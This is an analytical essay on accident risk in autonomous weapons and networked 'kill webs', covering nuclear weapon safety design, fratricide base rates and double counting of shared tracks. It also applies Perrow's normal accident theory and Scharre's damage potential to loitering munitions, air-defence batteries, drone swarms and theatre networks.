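Officials also had to decide how small a chance of accidental explosion counted as "never". One early Pentagon study proposed allowing a yearly chance of 1 in 125 for atomic bombs and 1 in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs. A standard set in 1968, and essentially still in force, allows at most a 1 in a billion chance over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and 1 in a million in an accident.

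There had been too few crashes to confirm such odds by counting them, so Sandia's engineers studied how parts behave in fires and other accidents. They found that circuit boards and switches failed in unexpected ways. To deal with this, they enclosed the parts needed for detonation in a barrier against stray electricity. A switch called a stronglink lets current through the barrier only after receiving one complex pattern of pulses, and it locks if it receives a wrong one. The bomb also cannot explode without its weaklink, a part that fails in a fire before the barrier or the stronglink can. Two safety subsystems that each fail once in 1,000 accidents give a combined risk of one in a million, but only if no single cause can defeat both.

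This design avoids much of the dilemma because a burning aircraft is physically very different from an ordered attack. Engineers can make a bomb inert in a fire without making it much less reliable over its target. The problem is harder for an autonomous weapon because friendly and enemy vehicles may produce almost the same sensor readings.

### When the link goes dead

An American missile crew that hears nothing from headquarters does not launch. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first American directive on the subject, applied a similar principle to uncrewed vehicles. It required designers to ensure that a semi-autonomous weapon on such a vehicle would not choose new targets after losing contact, though it could still attack a target that its operator had already selected.

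Having a weapon stop whenever it loses its link is safe, but it lets an enemy disarm the weapon by jamming. CSIS says most of today's uncrewed systems become useless once they lose contact with their operator, and the Congressional Research Service gives operating with poor or no communications as a main reason for wanting autonomous weapons. A weapon meant to fight while jammed has to keep following its last instructions after it loses its link, even if its commander would now like to withdraw them.

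Horowitz, a former Pentagon official whose office revised the directive, considers a missile of this kind in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). It searches for a target with its own computer vision, and nobody can overrule it after launch. Horowitz argues that people still exercise judgement, because a commander authorizes the attack and an operator launches the missile, much as with existing guided missiles. This is a good argument about who is responsible, but it does less to show that the missile is safe, because both people decide before the missile has found a target.

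A commander can limit the risk by restricting where and for how long the weapon may search for targets. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a weapon that cannot complete its attack within such limits to break off or get further input from its operator. If its communications are jammed, it cannot get that input and must break off. The commander still faces the always/never dilemma when choosing the limits. Wider limits give the weapon more chances to find a target that has driven a few miles away, but also more chances to encounter something the commander never considered.

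Perimeter was a Soviet system for retaliating after a surprise nuclear attack. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) describe the basic idea in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, though accounts of the details differ. Officers would switch the system on in a crisis. If its sensors then detected a nuclear explosion, it would check for contact with the military leadership and wait, for somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour, for an order to halt. If it received no response, it would move closer to retaliating. This design made retaliation after a real attack more reliable, but it considerably increased the risk of a launch nobody had ordered, since a broken cable could cut off contact just as the leadership's death would.

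### Ten thousand friends and ten attackers

Autonomy also replaces a single launch decision with thousands of decisions about targets. An air defence network's sensors produce a track for each moving object, and software estimates the probability that the object is hostile. Someone must choose how high that probability has to be before a weapon fires.

Suppose the network is tracking 10,000 friendly objects and 10 hostile ones. The error rates below are invented, but any classifier that sometimes confuses the two groups requires this kind of choice.

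| | Strict setting | Loose setting |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile tracks missed | 10% | 1% |
| Friendly tracks engaged | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| Expected number of missed attackers | 1 | 0.1 |
| Expected number of fratricides | 1 | 10 |
| Share of all engagements that are fratricides | 10% | about 50% |

At the loose setting, the software correctly identifies 99.9 percent of friendly tracks, yet half the tracks it engages are friendly, because friendly tracks outnumber hostile ones a thousand to one. Moving from the strict setting to the loose one stops 0.9 more attackers on average and causes nine more fratricides. The loose setting is therefore better only if a missed attacker does more than ten times as much harm as a fratricide. That may be true if the attackers are missiles heading for a crowded ship and the friendly tracks are mostly cheap drones, but it is almost certainly false if the attackers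 are cheap drones and the friendly tracks are crewed aircraft.

Better sensors, or several kinds combined, could reduce both errors, but they would have to be extraordinarily good to achieve "never". If the chance of engaging each friendly track were only one in a million, the same as the limit for a bomb in an accident, the chance of at least one fratricide in 10,000 tracks would still be 1 percent. After 100 days with that many tracks each day, it would be 63 percent, assuming the errors are independent.

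### What war does to the setting

War can change the best setting even if nobody becomes careless. Suppose a mass attack raises the number of hostile tracks from 10 to 1,000, while the number of friendly tracks stays at 10,000. The strict setting then misses 100 attackers and the loose one misses 10. Loosening the setting therefore intercepts 90 more attackers but causes nine more fratricides, and a commander may sensibly choose to do it. The danger is that the setting stays loose after the attack, when the network would again hit as many friends as enemies.

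Armed forces rarely publish such settings, so the evidence of how they use them in wartime is indirect. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that has defended US Navy ships since 1980, normally fires under an operator's direct control. When more threats arrive than a person can handle, the operator can switch it to automatic. Horowitz reports that the navy has used it safely for decades, recently against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. This record shows that a crew can loosen control briefly without disaster, at least with a short-range gun defending a single ship, which has far fewer friendly tracks to misidentify than a regional network would.

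The 2012 directive required senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but they could ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive every requirement except the legal review in cases of "urgent military operational need". Allowing some waivers is reasonable, since a slow review can also lead to deaths. But they apply just when the pressure to accept a poorly tested weapon is greatest.

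Horowitz and colleagues similarly predict that states will accept riskier automation of their nuclear forces if they doubt those forces would survive a first strike. By the same logic, a losing army would probably accept a looser setting than a winning one. Fratricide tends to make armies more cautious. After Patriot missile crews shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq in 2003, the U.S. Army began training crews not to trust the system's identifications blindly.

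### Where the nuclear comparison holds and fails

The comparison with nuclear weapons holds best for the pressures on the people who choose the safeguards. In both cases safety competes with military effectiveness, and if safeguards make a weapon too hard to fire, troops will have a reason to work around them. Some nuclear methods may also carry over. For example, Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, proposes using cryptographic codes to authenticate orders to AI-run forces.

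A code can verify who gave an order, but not whether a weapon's target is an enemy. Sandia's engineers could invent a signal unlike anything in nature and make the bomb wait for it, but designers of an autonomous weapon can't control what the enemy looks like. The nearest equivalent is identification friend or foe (IFF), the signals military aircraft use to show that they are friendly. However, a bomb that doesn't receive its signal stays inert, whereas a friendly aircraft whose IFF breaks down loses some of its protection.

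A drone force makes many more decisions than a nuclear force, and less is at stake in most of them, so its commanders can tolerate some mistakes. Armed forces have always accepted some losses to their own fire, and Horowitz writes that "some degree of accidents are inevitable" with any weapon. American policy reflects the difference. The government promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop for decisions on nuclear use, but Horowitz stresses that no such requirement exists for conventional autonomous weapons.

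A force that honestly recorded its frequent, smaller errors could estimate its error rates and adjust the setting, which bomb engineers could never do from a handful of crashes. But the harm from a conventional error has no fixed limit. Horowitz and colleagues warn that autonomous weapons fighting at machine speed could escalate a conflict that neither side meant to widen. If the target belongs to a nuclear power, a single wrong classification could have far worse consequences than the average one.

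## How linking sensors and weapons in one network tightens coupling

The fratricide estimates above assume that each wrong classification leads to one wrong engagement. This assumption is reasonable for a ship's gun with its own radar, but in a network that passes tracks between units, a dozen crews may act on the same wrong classification, and each may have less time to question it than a crew working alone.

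### One target, by chain and by web

Armed forces use the term "kill chain" for the steps of an attack, which in simplified form are detecting an object, identifying it, deciding whether to attack, firing, and assessing the result. Suppose a drone's camera picks up a truck that may be carrying an anti-ship missile, on a coast where allied troops are also moving. In the older arrangement, the drone's operator reports the truck to an analyst, who types its position into a second system and compares the image with earlier ones. A targeting officer looks up where friendly units are, and a commander approves the strike. An artillery battery receives the coordinates by voice, reads them back, and works out how to aim. Afterwards, another drone crew assesses the damage.

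Most of these hand-offs exist because the systems don't connect, not because anyone designed them as safety checks. GAO's *Defense Command and Control* (2025) describes the usual method as "swivel chair" analysis, in which an analyst takes in data from several systems and enters it by hand. Still, each hand-off puts the target in front of a new person, and the delay gives someone a chance to find out that it belongs to an ally. But an analyst who retypes hundreds of coordinates will sometimes get a digit wrong, so a network that ends retyping removes a cause of accidents as well as the delay.

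In a kill web, any suitable sensor can pass a target to any suitable weapon. In an example from Stars and Stripes (2025), a ship or jet detects a target and sends the data for rapid analysis, and ground forces then strike. The table compares the older arrangement with the fullest version of a kill web, which goes further than most existing networks.

| Step | Separate systems | Kill web | What disappears |
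|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Operator reports what the camera shows | Sensor posts a track to a shared picture | A conversation about how clear the image was |
| Identify | Analyst compares several sources | Software merges reports and attaches a label | A second person's look at the original image |
| Decide | Commander waits for targeting staff | Software ranks targets and weapons for approval | Time in which new information could arrive |
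| Fire | Battery reads back and plots the coordinates | Weapon receives the target data directly | The read-back |
| Assess | Another crew looks before any second strike | Sensors update the picture and software proposes the next shot | The pause between attacks |

Linking sensors and weapons in one network also multiplies the possible paths between them. If each of 100 sensors serves its own weapon, there are 100 paths, but if every sensor can serve all 100 weapons, there are 10,000. Each new path is another way to reach a target, but it can also carry an error to a weapon.

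### The programmes in late 2026

Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2) is the US programme to connect sensors and weapons across all its armed services. Officials later added "Combined" to the name, making it CJADC2, to signal that the United States fights alongside allies (Demarest, 2023, *Why 'JADC2' needs yet another 'C,' according to Pentagon officials*). The concept guides many separate projects, and GAO notes that it covers only selected American assets.

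Progress on CJADC2 was slow for years. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced a "minimum viable" version in February 2024 (Demarest, 2024, *Pentagon achieves 'minimum viable' version of CJADC2, Hicks says*). Fourteen months later, GAO found that the services, six years in, were still pursuing their projects largely in isolation and without clear goals. This failure was not entirely bad for accident risk, because it preserved some of the slack that the planners wanted to remove.

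The Pentagon's AI chief said that Maven Smart System, software that gathers battlefield data and helps staff find targets, has replaced "six, eight, ten" older analysis systems (Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). More than 100,000 personnel use it (Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The army is also replacing its older command networks with one called Next Generation Command and Control. A corps in Texas was the first to make the change under a new fielding process (Lawrence (2026), *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). In October the army gave the defence company Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to extend the network to more units (Lawrence (2026), *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*). These figures show how many people will work from common data,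 but they are not evidence that any sensor can yet feed any weapon.

Mosaic warfare, a concept introduced in 2017 by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, goes further than connecting existing forces. Its designers compared a conventional force to a jigsaw puzzle, in which each expensive ship or aircraft fits one place and leaves a hole if the enemy destroys it. A mosaic force would consist of many small, cheap, interchangeable units that commanders could combine in different ways, like tiles. One DARPA programme, Adapting Cross-Domain Kill-Webs, developed software to help commanders choose sensors and weapons from different services and combine them at short notice.

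A new headquarters may eventually take charge of many such units. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston (2026), *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Each service would set up its own component (Myers and Tucker (2026), *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*). An internal Pentagon memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the deadline for initial operations (Vincent (2026), *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January.

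Congress must authorize a new combatant command, although according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if it doesn't. For now the command is a project team whose approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems. The mission doesn't specify how those systems will share targets, so the Pentagon can still decide which checks to keep.

### Shorter delays, shared data and automatic pairing

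A kill web removes hand-offs, so a fault takes less time to travel from a sensor to a weapon. In principle, it can also help people react in time. If a missile will arrive in ten minutes and the network saves four minutes of typing, the crew could use those four minutes for checking. But GAO reports that the Pentagon wants the network so that commanders can act more quickly, and a commander who expects the enemy to shoot first will probably use the saved minutes to fire sooner.

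Shared data tightens coupling even without time pressure. In June 1980, officers recognized that NORAD's missile warnings were false partly because different command posts were receiving different numbers. A better-integrated network would have shown every post the same false attack. Replacing several analysis systems with one can remove these useful discrepancies, though systems that drew on the same sensors were never fully independent.

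Automatic pairing removes another pause because software matches a weapon to each target as soon as it appears in the shared picture, without waiting for someone to request one. Pairing also makes the response to one target depend on unrelated targets. If the software commits two interceptors to an aircraft that isn't a threat, other batteries must cover the real attackers, so one misidentified aircraft changes assignments across the network.

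Suppose a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF transmitter flies back towards a defended coast. A ship's radar detects it, and the ship's software labels it hostile and posts the track to the shared picture. A missile battery farther along the coast picks up a faint echo from the same aircraft, and its software matches the echo to the existing track and adopts the label. The picture now shows a hostile aircraft detected by two sensors, and the pairing software assigns the battery to shoot it down. If an officer on the ship notices the mistake 40 seconds later, the correction has to reach the battery before it fires, because a missile already in flight may have no way to receive it.

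The battery copied its "hostile" label from the ship, so the second sighting adds no evidence, even though it looks like confirmation. As in the earlier example, suppose there are 1,000 friendly tracks for every hostile one. Suppose also that the software is 100 times as likely to attach the label "hostile" to an enemy as to a friend. One such label raises the odds that the track is hostile from 1:1,000 to 1:10, a probability of about 9 percent. A second, independent label would raise the odds to 10:1, or about 91 percent. With a copied label, the probability stays at about 9 percent, and a crew that counts both labels will overestimate that probability tenfold.

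Engineers call this problem double counting. They can attach a record of origin to each report so that software counts it only once, but this works only if the record survives every transfer between systems built by different companies and countries. The example is invented, but data-link and IFF failures contributed when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter in December 2024.

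### Mission command in a network

Hopes for a connected force predate JADC2. Advocates of network-centric warfare, an American doctrine that took shape in the late 1990s, expected units with good data links to share one view of the battle and coordinate themselves. Such self-coordination fits well with mission command, in which a commander states the aim and lets subordinates choose how to achieve it.

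Dutch researchers Bart van Bezooijen and Eric-Hans Kramer applied normal accident theory to networked forces in 2014. They argued that armed forces use information technology to remove slack in time, and that "being quicker is a form of tighter coupling". War also produces interactions that nobody planned, so a faster network faces Perrow's dilemma of needing central control and local judgement at once. Van Bezooijen and Kramer concluded that networked forces need mission command, but that it works only if the units depend weakly on each other.

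Kramer (2016), in *Have ICT innovations turned the principle of "organizational choice" into the principle*, points out that armies tend to consist of specialized units, such as a helicopter squadron or a drone battery, rather than self-contained ones, and that most tasks need several of them. The Dutch task force in the Afghan province of Uruzgan had 49 units, which makes 1,176 possible pairs. Four self-contained units would make only six. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference because it leaves out the connections inside each larger unit. If the 49 units formed four groups of 12 or 13, there would be 276 pairs within the groups and six between them, for a total of 282, about a quarter of the original number.

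Kramer's main evidence comes from a drone unit in Uruzgan, Afghanistan. The unit had trained in closed airspace at home, and in Uruzgan one of its drones nearly hit an Apache helicopter just after launch. The control tower ordered take-offs at exact times without knowing that the drone's engine had to warm up first. Intelligence staff asked the crew to look for a red car, but the drone had a black-and-white camera. Kramer argues that better data links would not have prevented these problems, because people who don't know that their work affects another unit don't know what to ask it.

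He considers the objection that this unit was new to such missions and poorly connected, and answers that a colleague found similar problems in other units and on other missions. The case is good evidence for hidden interactions, the complexity half of Perrow's theory. It is much weaker evidence about speed, since the task force was slow and had few serious incidents. The argument that faster networks are more tightly coupled rests mainly on reasoning, and it holds only where armed forces use the saved time to act sooner. Perrow also doubted the doctrine, and Kramer quotes him dismissing its promises as "bulleted boy scout homilies".

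### Losing a node and believing one

The designers of mosaic warfare claim that their networks loosen coupling. If the enemy destroys one launcher, another takes its place, so no single loss stops the operation. This matches several of Perrow's indicators of loose coupling and fits his later, more hopeful view of loosely joined systems.

Connected units may also need to know very little about each other. Miller and Winkowski's *Loose Couplers as an Information Design Strategy* describes net-centric operations as based on loose coupling among participants. Their example is Cursor on Target, a message format that lets systems exchange a small amount of important, structured information, so one team can rebuild its software without disrupting everyone else's. Other advocates use "loosely coupled" to describe local units that are free to act within a commander's broad aims.

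This view has some practical support. *Caught in the Net*, a 2009 article on what the financial crisis could teach networked forces, quotes a 2006 Pentagon review of the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, where ground troops could direct drones flown by pilots in Nevada and so didn't need a pilot nearby. A network can also help crews catch mistakes. A crew with a faulty radar may have nothing to compare it with unless it can ask other crews on the network whether they see the same aircraft.

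Both sides are right, because they mean different things by "coupling". Functional coupling is the degree to which losing one node stops others from working. Informational coupling is the degree to which others act on a node's reports before anyone checks them. If a missile destroys a radar, its reports stop and the network can switch to another radar. But a radar that reports an aircraft that isn't there still appears to be working, so the network passes the false report on.

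False data is also harder for a network to tolerate than missing data. A network with three sensors can still use one if the other two go silent, but if two report the same false target, a majority vote will choose that target. Computer scientists similarly distinguish crash faults, in which a component stops, from Byzantine faults, in which it may keep running and send wrong data. Systems generally need more redundant components to withstand Byzantine faults.

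The same design choice can loosen one kind of coupling and tighten the other.

| Design choice | Functional coupling | Informational coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Add interchangeable launchers | Looser | Little change |
| Give all units one shared picture | Looser, since a unit can fight without its own radar | Tighter |
| Pair weapons with targets automatically | Looser, since software finds substitutes quickly | Tighter |
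| Require two independent sensors before firing | Tighter, since both must work | Looser |
| Make the weapon confirm the target itself | Tighter, since its own sensor must work | Looser |

This trade-off arises because interchangeable units have to rely on each other. A launcher can accept targets from any sensor only if its crew or software does so without first taking time to learn how reliable that sensor is. Short standard messages help units that haven't worked together before to cooperate, but they can leave out a reason for doubt, such as a blurred image.

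The table also shows the always/never dilemma. Loose functional coupling helps a force fire when it should, while loose informational coupling helps keep it from firing when it shouldn't. If two independent sensors must agree before a force attacks, a single false track can't trigger an attack, but an enemy can prevent one by jamming either sensor. Mosaic designers worry most about an enemy destroying parts of the force, so they have naturally concentrated on surviving losses.

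Autonomy doesn't have to tighten informational coupling. A drone that attacks only after its own camera confirms the target restores one of the checks the network removed. This helps only if the drone's software doesn't share the flaw that produced the false track.

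## Where networks of autonomous weapons fall on Perrow's chart

None of the military entries on Perrow's chart closely matches a network of autonomous weapons. Perrow put early-warning systems and nuclear weapons accidents in the complex, tightly coupled corner, and "military adventures" with universities, among activities that are complex but loosely coupled. An automated network can be as fast as an early-warning system and as varied as a military campaign, so it could plausibly belong in either place.

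### Four cases

Comparing four systems of increasing size on Perrow's indicators shows what changes a weapon's position on the chart. The first is a single loitering munition, an uncrewed aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. It searches for enemy radars in an area without friendly forces or civilians, and nobody can recall it. The second is an air-defence battery with one radar and several launchers, which fires automatically while its crew watch. The third is a swarm of 50 drones that share sightings and divide targets among themselves, with an operator who can call them off by radio. The fourth is a theatre network that joins the batteries, swarms, ships and aircraft of several countries across a whole war zone. Its software pairs targets with weapons, which then fire without anyone's approval.

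The ratings below are judgements rather than measurements, and some could reasonably go the other way.

| Interactions | Loitering munition | Air-defence battery | Drone swarm | Theatre network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | Linear: alone in the area | Complex: nearby radars can interfere | Complex: drones share airspace and radio channels | Linear: sites are far apart |
| Connections | Linear: each part has one job | Complex: one radar serves every launcher | Complex: one data link carries every kind of message | Complex: one picture serves every weapon |
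| Subsystems | Linear: no other unit depends on it | Linear: radar, crew and launcher work in sequence | Complex: each drone's choice changes the others' | Complex: one assignment changes many others |
| Substitution | Complex: no second seeker | Complex: no second radar | Linear: drones are interchangeable | Linear: many sensors and launchers |
| Feedback loops | Linear: only the homing loop | Linear: few | Complex: drones react to each other's reactions | Complex: each shot changes the shared picture |
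| Controls | Linear: limits set before launch | Complex: one setting changes the effect of another | Complex: one order reaches drones doing different jobs | Complex: settings from many headquarters overlap |
| Information | Complex: no report back | Complex: crew see tracks, not aircraft | Complex: operator sees a summary | Complex: labels arrive without the original image |
| Understanding | Linear: simple rule for choosing targets | Linear: long experience | Complex: group behaviour is hard to predict | Complex: behaviour changes as units join |
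| **Rated complex** | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

| Coupling | Loitering munition | Air-defence battery | Drone swarm | Theatre network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Tight: nobody can pause it | Tight: attackers arrive within minutes | Tight: drones act on shared sightings at once | Tight: weapons don't wait for approval |
| Order of steps | Tight: search, home in, explode | Tight: detect, identify, fire | Loose: drones can take targets in any order | Loose: units can attack in any order |
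| Ways to reach the goal | Tight: one | Loose: automatic or manual fire | Loose: many routes | Loose: many weapons |
| Slack | Tight: one warhead | Tight: few interceptors | Loose: spare drones | Loose: spare units |
| Buffers and backups | Tight: only the preset limits | Loose: crew can cut the power | Tight: only the stop order | Tight: only the checks that designers kept |
| Substitutes | Tight: none in flight | Tight: only missiles that fit | Loose: any other drone | Loose: many launchers |
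| **Rated tight** | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The munition is in the same part of the chart as a dam. It leaves no room for correction, but its interactions are simple, so if it hits the wrong thing, investigators should be able to find the part that failed. Perrow's theory would predict component failure accidents for such a weapon.

The battery is closer to the dangerous corner, and a friendly-fire accident in Iraq supports rating its layout and controls as complex. On 2 April 2003, according to Scharre, a Patriot battery's radar showed an incoming missile that didn't exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference. The crew brought the battery from standby to "ready" so that they could respond. But the battery was in automatic mode, in which "ready" amounted to permission to fire, and it launched a missile that killed the pilot of an American fighter. Army investigators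 never established why the missile homed in on that aircraft.

The swarm and the network score as complex but loosely coupled, which would put them near universities on Perrow's chart. This seems wrong for weapons that can pass on a false target and attack it within seconds. They score as loosely coupled because four of Perrow's six coupling indicators (order, methods, slack and substitutes) mainly measure functional coupling, which is loose in a swarm because any drone can replace another. The other two, delay and buffers, are closer to measures of informational coupling, and the swarm and the network are tightly coupled on both.

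Rating a system separately for each hazard makes more sense than giving it a single rating. A swarm is loosely coupled with respect to the loss of drones, but complex and tightly coupled, like a nuclear plant, with respect to a false target. Perrow's definition of tight coupling depends on the time left to intervene, so it favours the second rating for accidents.

### Damage potential

Perrow's chart does not show how much harm a failure would do. Scharre proposed a measure he called damage potential, the amount of damage a failing weapon could do before a person corrects it. This depends on how hazardous the task is in its surroundings and how long the failure lasts. A weapon with large bombs is more hazardous than one with a taser, and a weapon that attacks people endangers civilians more than one that attacks radars. A weapon's rate of fire, amount of ammunition and range also matter.

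Scharre compared four anti-radar weapons that could all use the same seeker and targeting software. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its operator has chosen. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can search for more than two and a half hours. If the software mistakes a civilian object for a radar, either weapon can destroy only one wrong target, but the Harpy is much more likely to come across one. The other two weapons were hypothetical drones that could carry several missiles and stay up for perhaps 8 to 24 hours. One would send each target to a person for approval. The other would attack without approval and could repeat the same mistake until it ran out of missiles.

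The longer a faulty launcher runs before someone stops it, the more wrong shots it can fire. Suppose a launcher holds 16 missiles and can fire one every four seconds, and a fault makes its software label every friendly aircraft hostile. If plenty of friendly aircraft are in range and someone stops the launcher after *T* seconds, the number of wrong shots is *T*/4, rounded up, to a maximum of 16.

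Now suppose an operator must approve each shot and approves a wrong target with probability *a*. The first refusal reveals the fault and ends the firing, so the expected number of wrong shots is *a* + *a*² + … + *a*¹⁶.

| Arrangement | Expected wrong shots |
|---|---|
| Approval needed, operator accepts half of wrong targets | 1 |
| Approval needed, operator accepts 90 percent of wrong targets | about 7 |
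| Automatic fire, supervisor stops it after 10 seconds | 3 |
| Automatic fire, supervisor stops it after 30 seconds | 8 |
| Automatic fire, nobody can stop it | 16 |

An operator who approves almost everything is hardly better than a supervisor who takes half a minute to react. But requiring approval still slows the weapon down, which gives other people time to notice the losses. Scharre compares the person who approves each shot to a circuit breaker, because one wrong engagement doesn't automatically lead to the next. The Patriot record in 2003 fits this comparison, since crews failed to prevent two shootdowns but regained control after each one.

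The automatic weapon can still fire fewer wrong shots on average. Suppose the approved weapon fails once in 1,000 missions and fires one wrong shot each time, while the automatic weapon fails once in 20,000 missions but empties its 16-round magazine. Over 100,000 missions, the approved weapon would fire 100 wrong shots and the automatic weapon 80. On these invented figures, a commander might prefer the automatic weapon, although each of its failures would be 16 times as large. Its lower failure rate doesn't rebut Scharre's argument, which is about the size of the worst failures.

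Damage potential has a practical advantage over the chart, because engineers can estimate much of it from a weapon's magazine, range and endurance without predicting how the weapon will fail. Dulac and colleagues make a similar point about ships, which can carry lifeboats even if nobody has listed every possible cause of sinking. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) set the upper limit by imagining that a hostile person has taken over the AI component and is trying to do as much harm as possible. They also distinguish the factors that determine whether people can step in: the delay before an output takes effect, how much operators can observe, how closely they pay attention, and whether they can correct the fault.

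### Borrie and Maas

*Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), was an early attempt to apply Perrow's theory to autonomous weapons. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, credits it to John Borrie, a researcher at the institute. Borrie expected at least some autonomous weapons to be complex and tightly coupled, or to be part of larger systems that are. The loitering munition could fall into the second group. It is simple in itself, but the decision to launch it may be complex if a theatre network's software classifies an area as empty and sends the munition there.

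Borrie thought that machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from examples, would make hidden interactions more likely. Even the people who run such a system don't fully understand what it has learned, and he noted that engineers could not formally prove how it would behave. His example was a weapon allowed to attack any unidentified vehicle in one area. Its designers have to make sure it detects when conditions change, such as when an ambulance or a bus full of civilians arrives.

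Borrie also expected safety to conflict with other military aims. A commander planning a surprise attack may value radio silence more than the ability to monitor a weapon and shut it down. Commanders also don't want their weapons to be too predictable, since an enemy could exploit that, but operators need predictability to notice that something is wrong. Borrie concluded that pairing people with machines would not be enough to prevent accidents, because automation often leaves the person with a harder job and a poorer view of what is happening.

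His reasoning is stronger on complexity than on coupling. He called machine-learning systems tightly coupled partly because many consist of a single network that is largely opaque once trained. But opacity is a sign of complexity in Perrow's scheme. An opaque program is loosely coupled if it recommends targets to an analyst who takes time to review them, but not if it is connected directly to a launcher.

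Maas, then a legal scholar at the University of Copenhagen, dealt with this difference more carefully. He argued that AI in general is prone to normal accidents, with two exceptions. A program that advises judges on prison sentences may be badly biased, but the courts act slowly enough for people to look for errors. In medicine and transport, everyone involved wants the system to work safely, so organizations have a reason to share what they learn from failures. Neither exception applies in battle, where speed is an advantage and the enemy wants the system to fail.

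Maas also pointed out that opaque software makes it harder to learn from near-misses, because operators may not recognize them. He recommended reducing coupling or opacity where possible, limiting a system's speed or autonomy outside the conditions it was built for, and using a variety of designs. He called these proposals largely speculative, but he was hopeful that AI systems would be easier to reconfigure than a nuclear plant.

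A year later, Maas (2019) drew a firmer conclusion in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?* Some governments and campaigners want to require "meaningful human control" over attacks, but he argued that assurances of such control are largely inadequate, since many military uses of AI will remain prone to normal accidents. That seems too sweeping, because an operator who can refuse targets can prevent later wrong shots, even though they may not prevent the first.

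### Can anyone measure the axes?

Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial disasters, has objected that Perrow never gave clear criteria for measuring complexity or coupling. Williams and Yampolskiy ran into this problem when they scored AI systems from 1 to 5 on both properties. They call rating the coupling "difficult and nebulous" and concede that complexity is subjective, because a process that baffles a new operator can seem simple to an experienced one.

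An experienced crew might say that the battery's controls and displays are clear, which would lower its complex ratings from five to three. A critic who thinks the radar and launchers affect each other in ways the crew don't understand could raise them to seven. The same disagreement arises over aircraft carriers. High-reliability researchers present them as complex, tightly coupled organizations that are nevertheless safe, but Dulac and colleagues, using Perrow's definitions, conclude that carriers are neither complex nor tightly coupled.

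Dulac and colleagues also argue that the axes overlap, because a system in which every part affects many others will produce unexpected interactions. Perrow's defenders can reply that dams are tightly coupled but not complex, while universities are complex but loosely coupled. The munition and the swarm similarly show that the two properties can vary separately. But the objection has some force for kill webs, where each new link between a sensor and a weapon adds an interaction and may also remove a pause.

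A more serious criticism is that the theory can explain any accident afterwards. Once a system has failed, an investigator can nearly always find several contributing causes and call their combination unforeseeable. Perrow limited this by writing that in the purest kind of system accident, nobody did anything seriously wrong, which is why he excluded Chernobyl and the Challenger explosion. His theory also predicts that accidents in mines, dams and factories will mostly be component failures. If investigators kept finding system accidents there, that would count against the theory.

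Those who apply the theory to weapons have been less strict than Perrow. Scharre and Maas both use Challenger as an example of a normal accident, and Borrie cites Chernobyl to show that accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly coupled systems. This looser version gives critics a good argument, because it covers far more accidents than Perrow's but it is hard to think of a disaster that would count against it. Perrow's strict version can be proved wrong, but it covers few real accidents, as Hopkins has also complained.

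Perrow warned that investigators blame an accident on conditions they find afterward, without checking how many other plants had the same conditions and no accident. The same warning applies to his theory, so researchers who study autonomous weapons should rate systems on his chart before any accident and include systems that never have one.

The claim of inevitability also needs a time limit. The 2023 essay *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* concludes that a normal accident involving AI is "only a matter of time", which no accident-free period could disprove. Williams and Yampolskiy quote other researchers' reply that "inevitability is immaterial for practical purposes" if the wait is longer than the system's life. An accident is inevitable in the long run whether the yearly risk is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10, but only the higher risk should worry the system's operators, because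 the chance of an accident in 30 years of service is about 3 percent at the lower risk and 96 percent at the higher.

War can shorten the wait for an accident by multiplying the opportunities for error, as in the earlier example of 10,000 friendly tracks. Scharre reports that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq there were 60 Patriot batteries and 41,000 coalition flights, so the batteries had perhaps millions of opportunities to misjudge a friendly aircraft. They fired in only 11 engagements, and two of those killed friendly aircrew. Having so many opportunities for error is a good reason to expect accidents from weapons used on a large scale, but this reasoning applies to simple errors as well as complex ones, so it doesn't by itself support Perrow's theory.

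### Ratings that depend on design

Reversing any two of the interaction ratings in the table could move only the battery across the halfway mark between linear and complex. The munition would remain at least half linear, and the swarm and the network at least half complex. The firmest result is therefore that large groups of cooperating weapons are complex. Their complexity depends on sharing information and changing each other's tasks, which is the main reason for connecting them. The chart leaves out other influences, such as how an armed force buys its software, which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding considers a better explanation of military accidents.

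The munition's rating as simple depends on the area staying empty. An operator can check a small area shortly before a four-minute flight, but a weapon that searches for hours may meet a ship or a vehicle that wasn't there at launch. The rating therefore also depends on the limits a commander sets on the search.

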